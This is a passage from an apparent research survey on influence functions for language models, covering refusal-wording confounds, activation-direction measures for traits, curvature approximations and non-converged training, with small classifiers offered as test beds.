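A chatbot can refuse a request in many ways, but researchers often measure influence on the loss for one particular answer. Suppose a model refuses half of all requests, using "I cannot help" and "I can't help" equally often. If further training makes it use only "I cannot help" when it refuses, the probability of that answer doubles from 25 to 50 per cent, but the model still refuses half of all requests. A score based on this answer would count training examples that changed only the wording as influences on refusal.

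Kowal and colleagues argue that the loss on a single answer favours training texts with similar wording. They replace it with $v^\top a(x_{\text{test}})$, where $a$ gives the model's internal activations and $v$ is a direction in them associated with a trait such as malice. Their measure worked best on all four of their datasets and took about as much compute as an ordinary influence function. The method depends on finding a direction that really corresponds to the trait.

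Li and colleagues argue more broadly that influence functions measure changes in parameters, which need not match changes in behaviour. Their experiment does not show that influence functions measure the wrong thing, because it relies on how far the parameters moved and ignores the direction. They fine-tuned Llama-2 on harmless data and, separately, on harmful data. Both versions moved a distance of 0.13 from the original parameters, but only one became unsafe. The two versions ended up 0.18 apart, as expected if they had moved at right angles to each other. Influence functions take direction into account because they multiply the change in the parameters by the gradient of the test loss.

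A small text classifier with two labels cannot reproduce the difference between a single answer and a general behaviour, because its only output is the label, and both the label and the loss depend on the same margin. A high correlation on a sentiment model therefore doesn't show whether the loss on one refusal represents a chatbot's general tendency to refuse. Small classifiers can still reproduce the bias toward similar wording, which Yeh and colleagues found with word overlap on BERT.

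#### Coarse approximations to curvature

On language models, the inverse Hessian may add little to an influence score. In 16 of 18 comparisons by Li and colleagues, LiSSA and plain gradient similarity were within one percentage point of each other in accuracy. They explain this with a theorem that the damped inverse is close to a multiple of the identity matrix if the Hessian has low rank, meaning that the loss curves in only a few directions.

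However, this requires damping much larger than all the curvatures, as well as low rank. Otherwise, the few steep directions could still matter a great deal. The near-identical results suggest that the LiSSA estimates made little use of curvature, but not that curvature is unimportant. When Luo and colleagues chose examples to rewrite in OLMo2-1B, EK-FAC scores worked better than plain gradient similarity.

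This problem is the easiest to study on a small classifier. For a spam filter with a few thousand word features, a researcher can compute the exact inverse Hessian, then add damping or substitute an approximation and see how the ranking of training examples changes. To test the effect of ignoring interactions between layers, the researcher needs a small neural network, because a linear model has only one layer. These experiments can show how an approximation goes wrong, but not how large the error is in a model with billions of parameters.

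#### Training stops before reaching an optimum

Luo and colleagues fine-tuned each model for 500 steps, a single pass through the data. The derivation of influence functions requires the gradients to cancel at the end of training, which such a run does not guarantee. Li and colleagues found that the accuracy of gradient-based scores was unstable across checkpoints, whereas feature similarity was consistently accurate.

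Methods that follow the training process do not need the model to reach an optimum, but they accumulate other errors. Deng and colleagues found that their predictions were less accurate when the learning rate was high or when many steps remained after the model had seen the example. Each step adds a small error from treating a curved path as straight. This helps explain how influence can be predictable in a slow, recorded run but not in a realistic one.

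Small classifiers can reproduce these effects well. Stopping a logistic regression early creates the same mismatch, and researchers can compare the result with the exact optimum. They can also vary the learning rate and the number of steps separately, which would take far too much computation on a large model. However, a linear classifier has no internal representations to reorganise during training. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss this kind of change in language models, including the formation of new circuits. Fine-tuning a BERT model shows these changes only to a limited extent at most, since pretraining has already formed most of its representations.
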